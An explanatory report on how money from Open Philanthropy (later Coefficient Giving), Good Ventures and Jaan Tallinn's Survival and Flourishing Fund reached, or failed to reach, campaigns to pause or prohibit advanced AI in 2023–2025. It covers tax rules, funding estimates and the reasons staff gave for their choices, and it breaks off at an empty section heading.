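# How money reached campaigns to pause or prohibit advanced AI, 2023–2025

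## What is restraint advocacy, and how small a share of AI safety money did it receive?

Restraint advocacy is public campaigning or lobbying to pause, slow or prohibit the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. It grew up alongside AI safety research, which looks for ways to make powerful systems do what their makers intend, and the two share many worries and some people. Research groups spend money on salaries and computing power, while advocacy groups spend it on organisers, lobbyists, advertisements and meetings. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes advocacy as mostly finding shared interests and building coalitions around them, with argument as only a part of the job.

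Few groups did this work before 2023. AI safety philanthropy came largely from a handful of donors close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money does the most good. The biggest funder was Open Philanthropy, which advises donors on grants and draws most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The second biggest was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a programme that recommends donations mostly from the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI a mainstream political issue, and new groups began asking for money for restraint advocacy, which these funders had little experience funding.

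### Three demands

A pause is a halt to training more capable frontier systems (the most advanced models of their day) until developers meet stated safety conditions. A prohibition is a ban, usually by international agreement, on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Other groups want strong regulation that would let developers continue, subject to licences, audits or legal liability.

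The main groups took up these demands in roughly this order:

- March 2023, pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that dates from 2014, publishes an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 2023, pause. PauseAI starts in the Netherlands and asks for a binding treaty, with inspection and a standing body to enforce it. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders, takes a similar demand to Congress.
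- 2023, regulation. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opens in Washington with a model law that would license advanced AI, require independent audits and give officials emergency powers.
- 2023, later prohibition. ControlAI starts in Britain, and by the end of 2024 it wants a ban on superintelligence.
- 2024, prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which dates from 2000, turns from research to public campaigning.
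- 2024, regulation. The AI Policy Network begins to lobby Congress, where Americans for Responsible Innovation is also at work.
- October 2025, prohibition. FLI publishes a second statement, asking for a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

MIRI is the most unusual entry because it is one of the oldest research institutes in the field, yet it became a campaigning group at about the same time as the newcomers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, traces a branch of mathematical research on idealised agents to MIRI and dates the institute's official move into communications and policy to 2024.

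Demands for licensing, a pause and a prohibition overlap. PauseAI US wants a treaty that bans superintelligence until people know how to control it, which is called a pause but is close to a conditional prohibition. A licensing law would also stop the field if its tests were so severe that no developer could pass them. The clearest difference is who has to satisfy the condition. Under a licensing law, one careful developer that passes can start its next training run, whereas a pause or prohibition stops every developer, however careful, until the condition holds for the whole field. A donor can easily favour one of these approaches and think the other reckless.

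### How a gift reaches a campaign

In the United States, a group's legal form largely determines what happens to a gift. The two forms relevant here are named after paragraphs of the tax code.

A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may not support candidates for office and may lobby only a little. Most charities can choose a fixed limit on lobbying, set at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of yearly spending and smaller percentages above that. No more than a quarter of this allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a bill. A charity that chooses this limit and spends $500,000 a year can therefore spend up to $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on grassroots lobbying.

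Tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday speech does, as attempts to influence specific legislation, so this restriction is looser than it sounds. A film about the dangers of superintelligence counts as education, but it becomes lobbying if it asks viewers to call their senator about a particular bill. Treasury rules treat a treaty as legislation only once the President's representatives begin to negotiate it. A group calling for a treaty that nobody has started to negotiate can therefore do much of that work as a charity.

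A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It may do unlimited lobbying in pursuit of its purpose, but its donors get no tax deduction. FLI has a 501(c)(4) arm alongside its 501(c)(3), as does the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco.

New groups often have neither status, because the paperwork takes months. They can instead use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on their behalf, keeps a fee and remains legally responsible for how they use the money. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, does this for some groups. Americans who give directly to foreign campaigns, such as Dutch or British ones, normally get no deduction.

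Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give under the rules in force from 2023 to 2025. The donor itemises deductions and pays tax at a marginal rate of 35 per cent, and the receiving group spends less than $500,000 a year.

| Route for the $10,000 | Cost to the donor after tax | What the group receives | Most it can spend on lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a 501(c)(3) | $6,500 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
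| Through a fiscal sponsor with a 5% fee | $6,500 | $9,500 | Some part of the sponsor's own allowance |
| Into a charitable fund that holds grant rounds | $6,500 | Anything from nothing to $10,000, months later | As for a 501(c)(3), if the fund chooses one |
| Straight to a 501(c)(4) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A donor willing to give up $10,000 after tax can give about $15,400 to the charity, which may spend about $3,100 of it on lobbying. The same donor could instead give $10,000 to the 501(c)(4), which may spend all of it on lobbying, more than three times as much. The better choice depends on whether the campaign is trying to change public opinion or the text of a bill.

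Grant rounds are too slow for a campaign that wants to respond to a bill within a month. SFF's 2026 applications closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives what in the field.

Many institutions do not give to 501(c)(4) groups, partly because of the law and partly out of habit. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying owes a penalty tax of 20 per cent of the grant. It may fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work, such as research or education, but it must vet the recipient, sign an agreement about the use of the money and collect reports. A donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants over time, works under similar rules, and most sponsoring charities restrict grants to other charities. Money given under these rules cannot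 pay for lobbying, which is usually the reason the recipient became a 501(c)(4). CAIP staff estimated that these barriers close off about 38 per cent of American giving, though that figure includes donors who tend to refuse as well as those who have no choice. The remaining donors are mostly living people who give from after-tax income, which helps to explain why a single rich individual can matter so much to this kind of group.

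Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that the source of money matters more in policy than in, say, delivering medicines, because a group's donors affect how officials see it. For example, a conservative group does better with conservative donors, and a European group with European donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees also want any one source to supply less than half of their budget, so a dollar from elsewhere can in effect allow Good Ventures to give another. If a group has no other donors, even a willing large funder could not fill its budget without exceeding that limit.

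### How much money there was

No ledger of AI safety giving exists, and the available totals do not measure quite the same thing.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Wider total | Where the wider total comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $46M | about $80M | Public grants of three funds |
| 2024 | $168M | $450–750M | A comparison with climate philanthropy |
| 2025 | $351M | $505–554M | Estimates for eight funders |
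| 2026, expected | over $1B | about $1.8B | Plans and projections for nine funders |

Grant records for 2023 show about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. These figures cover little besides research on risks from advanced AI. The later figures in the same column come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". Some of the apparent increase from 2023 to 2024 may therefore come from the broader category. The doubling from 2024 to 2025 is more reliable because both years use the same category.

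The wider total for 2024, $450–750 million, is an inference from Coefficient Giving's estimate that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times AI safety philanthropy in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own $168 million would then have been between a fifth and a little over a third of the field, yet Coefficient Giving made up about 70 per cent of the 2025 sum. Both shares can hardly be right under one definition of the field unless all other giving shrank in a single year. More likely, the factor of 20 is imprecise, or the estimate includes donors whom the lists of funders miss.

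The 2025 total is the sum of the rows in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*: $400 million from Coefficient Giving, $60 million from Longview Philanthropy (which advises large donors), $35 million from SFF, $30 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic, and $29 million from four smaller funders. That makes $554 million, or $505 million if Coefficient Giving's own figure replaces the Bulletin's guess. Some grants are counted twice because one funder passed money through another. The list omits FLI, although it makes grants and has campaigned for both a pause and a prohibition. It also omits government research money, which overtook philanthropy around 2023 according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, but that money would be of little use to a group that wants to lobby governments.

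### How much of it went to advocacy

Two figures for advocacy's share have circulated in the field, both from people at CAIP, which closed in 2025 when its money ran out. One is that there are three governance researchers for every advocate, and the other is that advocacy gets under 3 per cent of the money.

CAIP's executive director made the count in 2025, while the group was short of funds. He sorted people who worked on US AI governance by job title, using relevant organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications and public engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups in proportion. He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one.

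The ratio of researchers to advocates stays at roughly three to one or higher when the doubtful cases are counted differently. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI capabilities, and adding them to his original count as researchers raises it to 4.0. When he allowed for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, he still got almost three to one. The sorting itself is a bigger problem, because he judged quickly who worked on AI governance and kept the list private, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. An outsider could compile a similar list from public pages but couldn't simply check his.

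He concluded that the field had its staffing backwards. Work that supports a central task is useful in proportion to the number of people doing that task, so research that exists to equip advocates should employ fewer people than advocacy does. His conclusion follows if persuading officials is what the field lacks most. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes that view, and adds that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society did. Someone who doubts that anyone yet knows which rules would work could find the same ratio of 3.6 reasonable.

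The estimate of money is much rougher. A CAIP staff member made it after the group closed, in an appeal to readers to give to advocacy. He looked through the public grants of seven funders for gifts to 501(c)(4)-style direct advocacy groups, which lobby policymakers themselves. Open Philanthropy had publicly listed one such grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation. SFF had backed several groups. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excluded 501(c)(4) groups, and the Long-Term Future Fund did not appear to have funded any. From this he estimated that direct advocacy received under 2 per cent of publicly reported grants, though he said he had not fully run the numbers.

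He then adjusted for what the public record leaves out, which made the estimate less precise. He was 90 per cent confident that the true share lay between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone who knew the funding landscape told him 1 to 10 per cent, with a best guess of 2.5 per cent, which is close to the headline figure of "less than 3%". He also assumed that the field spent about $800 million a year, within a range of $400 million to $2 billion, which puts spending on advocacy at about $20 million. Applying the same 2.5 per cent to the $554 million for 2025 gives $14 million, and applying his whole range gives anything from under $6 million to $83 million.

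Public grant records may understate funding for advocacy in particular. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explains that its grants database generally omits money it advises from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of what it raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. Policy groups have the most to gain from a varied set of donors, and if Open Philanthropy steered outside donors towards them, the database would miss those gifts. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would favour the upper part of the staff member's range over his headline figure.

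Both men had an interest in a low number. CAIP's director describes the opening post of the series in which the headcount appeared as partly a fundraiser for his organisation, in the series overview, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. This doesn't show that either estimate is wrong, and both men explain their methods and doubts more fully than advocates usually do. An outside check would still be useful, but nobody without a stake in advocacy seems to have published one. The 3.6 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is identical to the CAIP figure and probably repeats it. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that SFF supported that year and assigns about $29 million of $34 million to AI, but it doesn't separate campaigners from researchers.

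*A Genealogy of AI Safety* provides the nearest thing to independent evidence. It records $18.4 million in governance grants in 2023, against $24.6 million for technical safety, but its governance figure includes both think tanks and lobbyists. Advocates made up a little over a fifth of the CAIP headcount. If they received the same share of the governance grants, they got about $4 million, or 5 per cent of the $80 million that the three funds gave that year. This estimate is only a plausibility check, because it relies on CAIP's headcount and applies 2025 staffing to 2023 money, but it suggests that a few per cent is the right order of magnitude.

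The figure for restraint advocacy could be lower or higher, because both estimates count spending by type of work, regardless of what policy the work calls for. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts as advocacy but does not ask for a halt. MIRI does ask for one, but it is a 501(c)(3) that mostly addresses the public, so it falls largely outside an estimate of 501(c)(4)-style lobbying. A film or an advertising campaign about superintelligence would too. Money for a pause or a prohibition therefore has to be traced donor by donor.

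## Why did Open Philanthropy hold back from funding calls for a pause?

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz hired no foundation staff when they began giving through Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), Stanford University's centre on philanthropy and civil society, that they instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell on a separate research project, which grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, and Good Ventures or another donor decided whether to fund them.

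A group that wanted money for AI policy work dealt with a programme officer, who investigated it and compared it with other possible grants. Officers often disagreed, and nobody voted on recommendations. A successful proposal normally went to Good Ventures. When staff liked a project but thought Good Ventures was the wrong donor, they could offer it to some of the 20 or more other philanthropists they advised, who declined most of these offers.

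A pause campaign could therefore fail to get a grant because staff did not recommend it or because no donor wanted to fund it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, said that for years the donor's decision was close to a formality. He recalled that until late 2023 staff told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought was much better than average. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance and policy grants, replied that this had never been true, because staff had always disagreed about which grants were good enough. Both agree that Open Philanthropy's relationship with Good Ventures later changed a great deal.

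### What it funded

Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy. It gave a grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and one employee, writing in a personal capacity, named two other recipients of money for AI policy advocacy: the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Sam Hammond, a policy analyst. The employee explained that both understood the technical problems and had a record of getting policy ideas across to the right people.

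Open Philanthropy published a list of 25 AI grants, most or all of them from around 2025, and labelled two more of them as advocacy. Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes of any kind, received $2.32 million, and Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian charity with similar aims, received $580,236. These two grants are the closest on the list to restraint advocacy, but neither group exists to demand a halt to AI development. The list includes no group that campaigns for a pause or a prohibition.

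The 24 grants with a stated amount total about $27.9 million, so the two advocacy grants made up roughly a tenth of the money. That is well above the 2.5 per cent that a CAIP staff member guessed for the whole field. However, his estimate covered only groups that lobby policymakers directly, and 25 grants are a small sample. Most of the rest went to universities, training programmes and research groups. Think tanks could get much more than campaigners did. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a 2025 grant to that think tank of $11.5 million over two years.

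Open Philanthropy's public records can also omit money that moved on its advice. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, but Open Philanthropy's list shows a general grant to Epoch of $4.1 million for that year. Gifts from other donors, which the database generally omits, may explain the difference. A small gift from one of those donors to a pause group could be missing for the same reason. So the records support only the conclusion that Open Philanthropy did not openly back restraint advocacy with Good Ventures' money.

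### The reasons its staff gave

Muehlhauser explained the thinking behind the AI grants in an online statement shortly after the November 2024 US elections. He warned that outsiders cannot infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. He therefore discussed the portfolio as a whole and did not say why any particular pause group went unfunded.

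He described a lot of uncertainty about how large the risks from AI are, which are worst, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. Open Philanthropy had therefore put most of its AI money into developing talent and producing basic knowledge, rather than into advocacy for specific interventions. Skilled people and good data are useful whichever policy turns out to be right, whereas a pause campaign is useful only if a pause, or another policy the campaign makes easier to pass, is a good idea.

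That reasoning is weaker if time is short. Someone who starts a fellowship this year may take several years to influence a law, and by then the systems in question may exist. Jason Green-Lowe, the CAIP director who counted researchers and advocates, also argued that the basic research was already done. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody was turning into draft laws or presenting to officials. Muehlhauser could reply that the existing proposals aren't necessarily good, and people who disagree about their quality will disagree about the value of more research.

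His other main reason was that a different funder might suit a group better. Some donors can move faster or accept restrictions that Good Ventures can't, and European or Australian policy groups may do better with local money. He said some organisations might also prefer a funder without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. These reasons could apply to PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands, or to almost any group that wants to stop those companies from training larger models. But he also described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible of the AI funders he advised, so if it was the wrong donor for a pause campaign, most of the others probably were too.

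In a later statement, Muehlhauser responded to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Since 2010, Muehlhauser's own reading of the arguments had been that everyone would *probably* die or lose most of their power if someone built it under anything like current conditions, but he was less sure after allowing for other people's views. He thought that people who expect catastrophe should say so loudly and repeatedly, and he called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

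Despite this apparent case for funding campaigns, he doubted that public argument could achieve much while the evidence remained unclear and AI had automated little of the economy and killed few people. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. Most concrete progress, he wrote, had come from dozens of people who worked for years mostly out of public view. His examples included export controls on chips, the network of government AI safety institutes, Europe's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of AI companies.

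His examples are good evidence that quiet work can produce modest rules. They are less useful for judging restraint advocacy, because none of those rules stops anyone from building superintelligence, and a campaigner for prohibition would not count them as much progress. The examples also come from a period when few people were paid to campaign in public, so quiet work had little competition. Still, his position is coherent, because a funder can want other people to speak out and still think its own money does more good elsewhere.

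### Karnofsky would have paused, but feared a partial pause

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, held more radical views than its grants suggested. Writing for himself in 2023, he estimated that if developers built advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were going, there was a 10 to 90 per cent chance that the world would end up run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, governments would already have stopped general improvements to AI worldwide and the construction of the specialised chips used to train it. Work would restart only when developers could show that the next step carried a negligible risk of catastrophe, and the world might spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps.

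He began the piece by disclosing that he was married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He hesitated over what a campaign for a pause would produce. Some countries might stop while others carried on and attracted the researchers. A law might ban large training runs but allow better chips and algorithms, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. Loose rules might lead careful developers to stop and leave the field to careless ones. A badly aimed law might restrict the release of models but not their training.

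He applied this reasoning to two cases. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those at the time, with broad public support and no fixed end date, would probably be good even if no other country joined and enforcement was weak at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president would probably cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and it had no effect on chips or algorithms. He had little confidence in either conclusion.

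In the meantime he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stop if its models become dangerous before its protections are ready. He argued that such a commitment was more likely to win broad agreement than an immediate pause, because people who doubted that the danger was close could support it too. He expected governments would eventually have to impose stricter rules. He also thought at least someone should try advocacy, partly to learn whether the public would respond, and he worried that people would mistake his silence for opposition.

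This is quite a strong case for modest, experimental spending on campaigns, but a weaker one for making them a major part of a portfolio, particularly if a half-successful campaign could do harm. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, disagrees with Karnofsky about that risk. She thinks public support for a pause helps at any level, because it makes smaller safety measures easier to pass, and that effective altruists wrongly treat anything short of a full international halt as failure. They could both be right, since Karnofsky was worried about bad laws, while Elmore was thinking mainly about the effect on public opinion. Which effect is larger would depend on how legislators responded to the pressure.

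### The charge that it served Anthropic

Elmore gave a blunter explanation in a fundraising appeal for 2026. She wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for refusing to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a campaign. She claimed to know now that they had done this because they served Anthropic's interests, and she accused them of lying to her. She did not quote the reasons or explain how she had learned the motive.

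The ties are real. Karnofsky disclosed his marriage and his financial interest, and he later left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic. *Dustin Moskovitz*, an entry on the largely machine-written reference site Longterm Wiki, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. The figure needs a better source, but if it is roughly right, Open Philanthropy's main donors had a lot of money in a company that a pause would have held back. Moving the stake into a nonprofit would reduce their personal gain from it, though their charitable giving could still depend on its value.

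Karnofsky's preferred policy also happened to suit Anthropic. A binding pause would have stopped its next large model, whereas a responsible scaling policy let the company continue under conditions it wrote itself. Yet he had publicly described a worldwide halt, including a halt to chip production, as his first choice. Such a halt would have cost his own household a great deal of money, which makes it less likely that he was trying to protect Anthropic.

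Muehlhauser's 2024 statement predates Elmore's accusation but addresses similar suspicions. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks, that their precautions were inadequate and that people should criticise them more often. He also said Open Philanthropy had funded organisations that regularly proposed rules nearly all of these companies seemed to oppose. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies, although two of the writers listed turned out to work for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

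Criticism of this kind shows that grantees were not generally required to be polite about Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy could still have been reluctant to fund the one policy that would have stopped the company's work. Jaan Tallinn is a more helpful comparison, because he was an early investor in Anthropic and his money still reached several advocacy groups through SFF. His example shows that a stake in the company doesn't necessarily prevent a donor from funding its opponents.

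The conflict of interest Elmore alleges is documented, and it is a good reason for outsiders to want more disclosure. Her claim that it determined the response she got in 2023 is an inference with little evidence to support it.

### Good Ventures' limits

In June 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would leave several areas that together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) also said that it had no plans to enter new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving included digital minds, meaning the possible moral status of AI systems, and wild animal welfare. Nobody in the discussion that followed identified pause campaigns as one of them.

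In the podcast interview *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka said he believed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions, so a project that merely looked strange could fail this test even if it carried little risk.

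Habryka had a personal stake, since the new limits excluded his organisation. His hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a reply but sent a written one, which the hosts read out at the end.

Moskovitz had already answered many of the same points in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*. He objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because every unusual grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He felt responsible for what his grantees did, he had disagreed with too many past results to trust by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He mentioned anxiety about possible retribution for his national political work, which he said was arguably separate from effective altruism. He also thought that some grants burdened the whole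 movement, and he hoped that other donors would take them on.

These comments confirm much of what Habryka described, though reputation was only part of it. The only limit on AI advocacy that Muehlhauser confirmed was that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre work. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such work to other donors. From these comments, it is easy to imagine Good Ventures also refusing a group that holds protests outside AI companies, but Muehlhauser did not confirm such a limit.

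The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Elmore says staff turned her away in 2023. By Habryka's own account, Good Ventures was then still approving nearly everything that reached it, or was only beginning to change. The 2023 response therefore looks more like the judgement of Open Philanthropy's staff than a donor's veto. Good Ventures' limits could explain more about 2024 and 2025, when staff would have had less reason to recommend a campaign they expected the foundation to reject.

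How much those limits mattered depends on how much other money Open Philanthropy could offer. Habryka claimed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90 per cent, excluding gifts donors would have made anyway, but conceded that it might be much lower in AI governance.

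Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and Habryka put Good Ventures' grants at about $600 million a year. By these figures, Good Ventures supplied roughly 86 per cent of the total. Habryka wanted to give Open Philanthropy only half the credit for a large pooled fund against lead poisoning. Halving all of the outside money in the same way raises the share to about 92 per cent, which would win him the bet but falls short of his original claim. By 2025 the share without that adjustment was nearer 80 per cent, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $200 million from other donors out of more than $1 billion.

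These totals cover every cause, including malaria and farm animals. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors gave more than $300 million over two years on Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly for global health. Muehlhauser said tens of millions had gone to groups working on catastrophic risks within about a year. There is no public breakdown for AI policy, so outsiders can't tell how much a pause group lost when Good Ventures was unavailable.

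### Who judged the applications, and by what standard

Green-Lowe suspected a simpler bias. In 2025 he looked up the careers of people who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He counted someone as a political advocacy expert if they had spent several years in politics or government and held at least one job persuading people to adopt a political position.

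Only one person clearly qualified. He counted five borderline cases as half an expert each and ten people with about a year of political experience as 15 per cent each, which brought the total to the equivalent of five experts. Using similar weights, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers, or almost four for every political expert.

Because the numbers are so small, the ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how the five borderline cases are weighted. It falls to 2.2 if all five are advocates and rises to 8.6 if all five are researchers. Some of the five were jobs that Longview had not yet filled. Researchers are in the majority even at the lowest ratio, so his description of the staff is probably right.

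His explanation of their decisions is less well supported. He argued that people like and understand work that resembles their own, and he noted that the ratio of researchers to advocates among grantmakers was close to the ratio in the field. He admitted he couldn't know what grantmakers were thinking. He also grouped together five funders that behaved differently, without comparing the staff of those that supported advocacy with the staff of those that didn't. The funders said they consulted outside political experts. He replied that many of these experts were quite junior and that nobody had to record when they ignored the experts' advice. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned down CAIP.

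More political experience might have helped CAIP, which wanted a licensing law. It's less clear that it would have helped PauseAI, because a veteran of Capitol Hill could easily think that a treaty to stop superintelligence had no chance and that money for it was wasted.

Green-Lowe's second complaint was that he found nothing like a written scorecard among AI safety funders. Before running CAIP, he had spent five years helping American counties use such scorecards to distribute money for homelessness services. A housing programme might earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the rules beforehand and saw the scores afterwards.

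He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, which covered an applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. But it assessed them "holistically", without published weights or scores, and he could connect the letter rejecting CAIP, which he published in full, to only about half of them. In the letter, staff praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. They also said they set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because donors for such groups were scarce, the tax treatment was worse and the work was more sensitive.

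The letter is an unusual record of why Open Philanthropy turned down an advocacy group, though CAIP was not asking for a pause. It confirms that the barriers to lobbying money affected a funding decision. Its details also show that staff had looked at CAIP's results, even if Green-Lowe could not tell what results would have been enough.

Funders had some answers to Green-Lowe's wider criticism. One grantmaker told him that advocates would chase whatever the scorecard measured, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe suggested also scoring the quality of meetings, and letting grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once proposed comparing projects by how much they reduced the probability of catastrophe per dollar, but later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right.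 Coefficient Giving defended a similar view in its renaming essay, saying that it compares and ranks grants qualitatively where the goal, such as a lower chance of catastrophe, is too hard to measure for each grant.

A scorecard would have made the treatment of pause groups easier to inspect, but not necessarily more generous. If its designers thought a pause campaign could backfire, they would have taken points off for that.

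### The fear of a backlash

The Open Philanthropy employee who described its advocacy grants also gave a personal opinion of the pause groups. The employee liked a protest at which Elmore's group handed Meta staff a research paper on the dangers of openly released models, and thought it valuable to make people aware of catastrophic risks. The employee found calls for a pause more complicated, because the public seemed to agree with the idea but it might alienate the experts whom policymakers trust. The employee also worried that these activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

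More generally, the employee wanted advocacy to make as few enemies as possible, keep AI safety from becoming one party's issue, and avoid using bad arguments to win short-term victories. Relatedly, Muehlhauser noted that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, and he considered work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected. A noisy campaign run by people from one side of politics could make that work harder.

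There was already some evidence that calling for a pause could help groups with more moderate proposals. The same employee credited FLI's pause letter with starting a public conversation in Europe that made policymakers more receptive to The Future Society, a nonprofit that was discussing detailed rules with them. Although the letter was controversial, the employee thought the two groups had complemented each other. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. The effect can also be negative, if the extreme group discredits everyone associated with the cause.

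One favourable case from Europe isn't enough to show which effect would dominate in Washington. The fear of a backlash is better supported than the claim about Anthropic because it is the documented opinion of an Open Philanthropy employee. But the employee was not speaking for the organisation, and it remains an inference that this fear decided any grant.

### Since the renaming

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly to show that it now works for many donors. Its programmes became funds that any large donor can join. Donors who prefer to choose for themselves can ask for a list of grants that matches their priorities. A pause group has more to gain from these lists, because donors who join a pooled fund still rely on the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff.

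Good Ventures had also relaxed its restrictions slightly by then. In an update on October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy said some proposals in areas such as futurism would be considered case by case. It expected to find funding for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

The organisation closed its open call for AI governance proposals on January 25, 2026. According to a copy of the notice on Granted AI, a grant-listing site, the organisation expected to keep increasing its AI governance giving that year but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The call had funded research, training, mentoring and general support for organisations. General support can cover public campaigning, but the Granted AI summary does not explicitly mention it.

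Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving invited founders to apply to Project Tailwind, which is meant to create new institutions for AI safety problems that nobody is working on. Coefficient Giving's largest known commitments remained in research. Epoch AI reported receiving three grants from the funder in 2026, totaling about $26 million. The largest, $22.7 million in October, exceeded the CAIP staff member's estimate of the whole field's annual spending on direct advocacy.

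## How did Jaan Tallinn's money reach advocacy groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund?

Campaigns that Open Philanthropy would not fund could turn to Jaan Tallinn, who helped build the file-sharing service Kazaa before he worked on Skype. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

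He also owns part of the industry that the letter asked to stop. He was an early investor in Anthropic and also invested in DeepMind, which Google now owns. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and points out that some of the company's growing value now pays for work on AI risk. Shapira, a podcast host, helped judge applications to SFF in 2026.

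Tallinn publishes his giving priorities, and the risk of extinction from AI comes first. As Shapira summarises them, he divides the work into "restrictive" and "constructive" efforts. Restrictive efforts include certification of large data centres, speed limits on training runs, liability laws, committees that could veto the release of large models, and global off switches. Constructive efforts accept that powerful AI may arrive anyway and try to make it go better, for instance with chips that can shut down automatically. A campaign for a pause would fit easily among the restrictive efforts, so Tallinn's stated views were no obstacle to funding one, though he leaves most funding decisions to other people.

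### From application to grant

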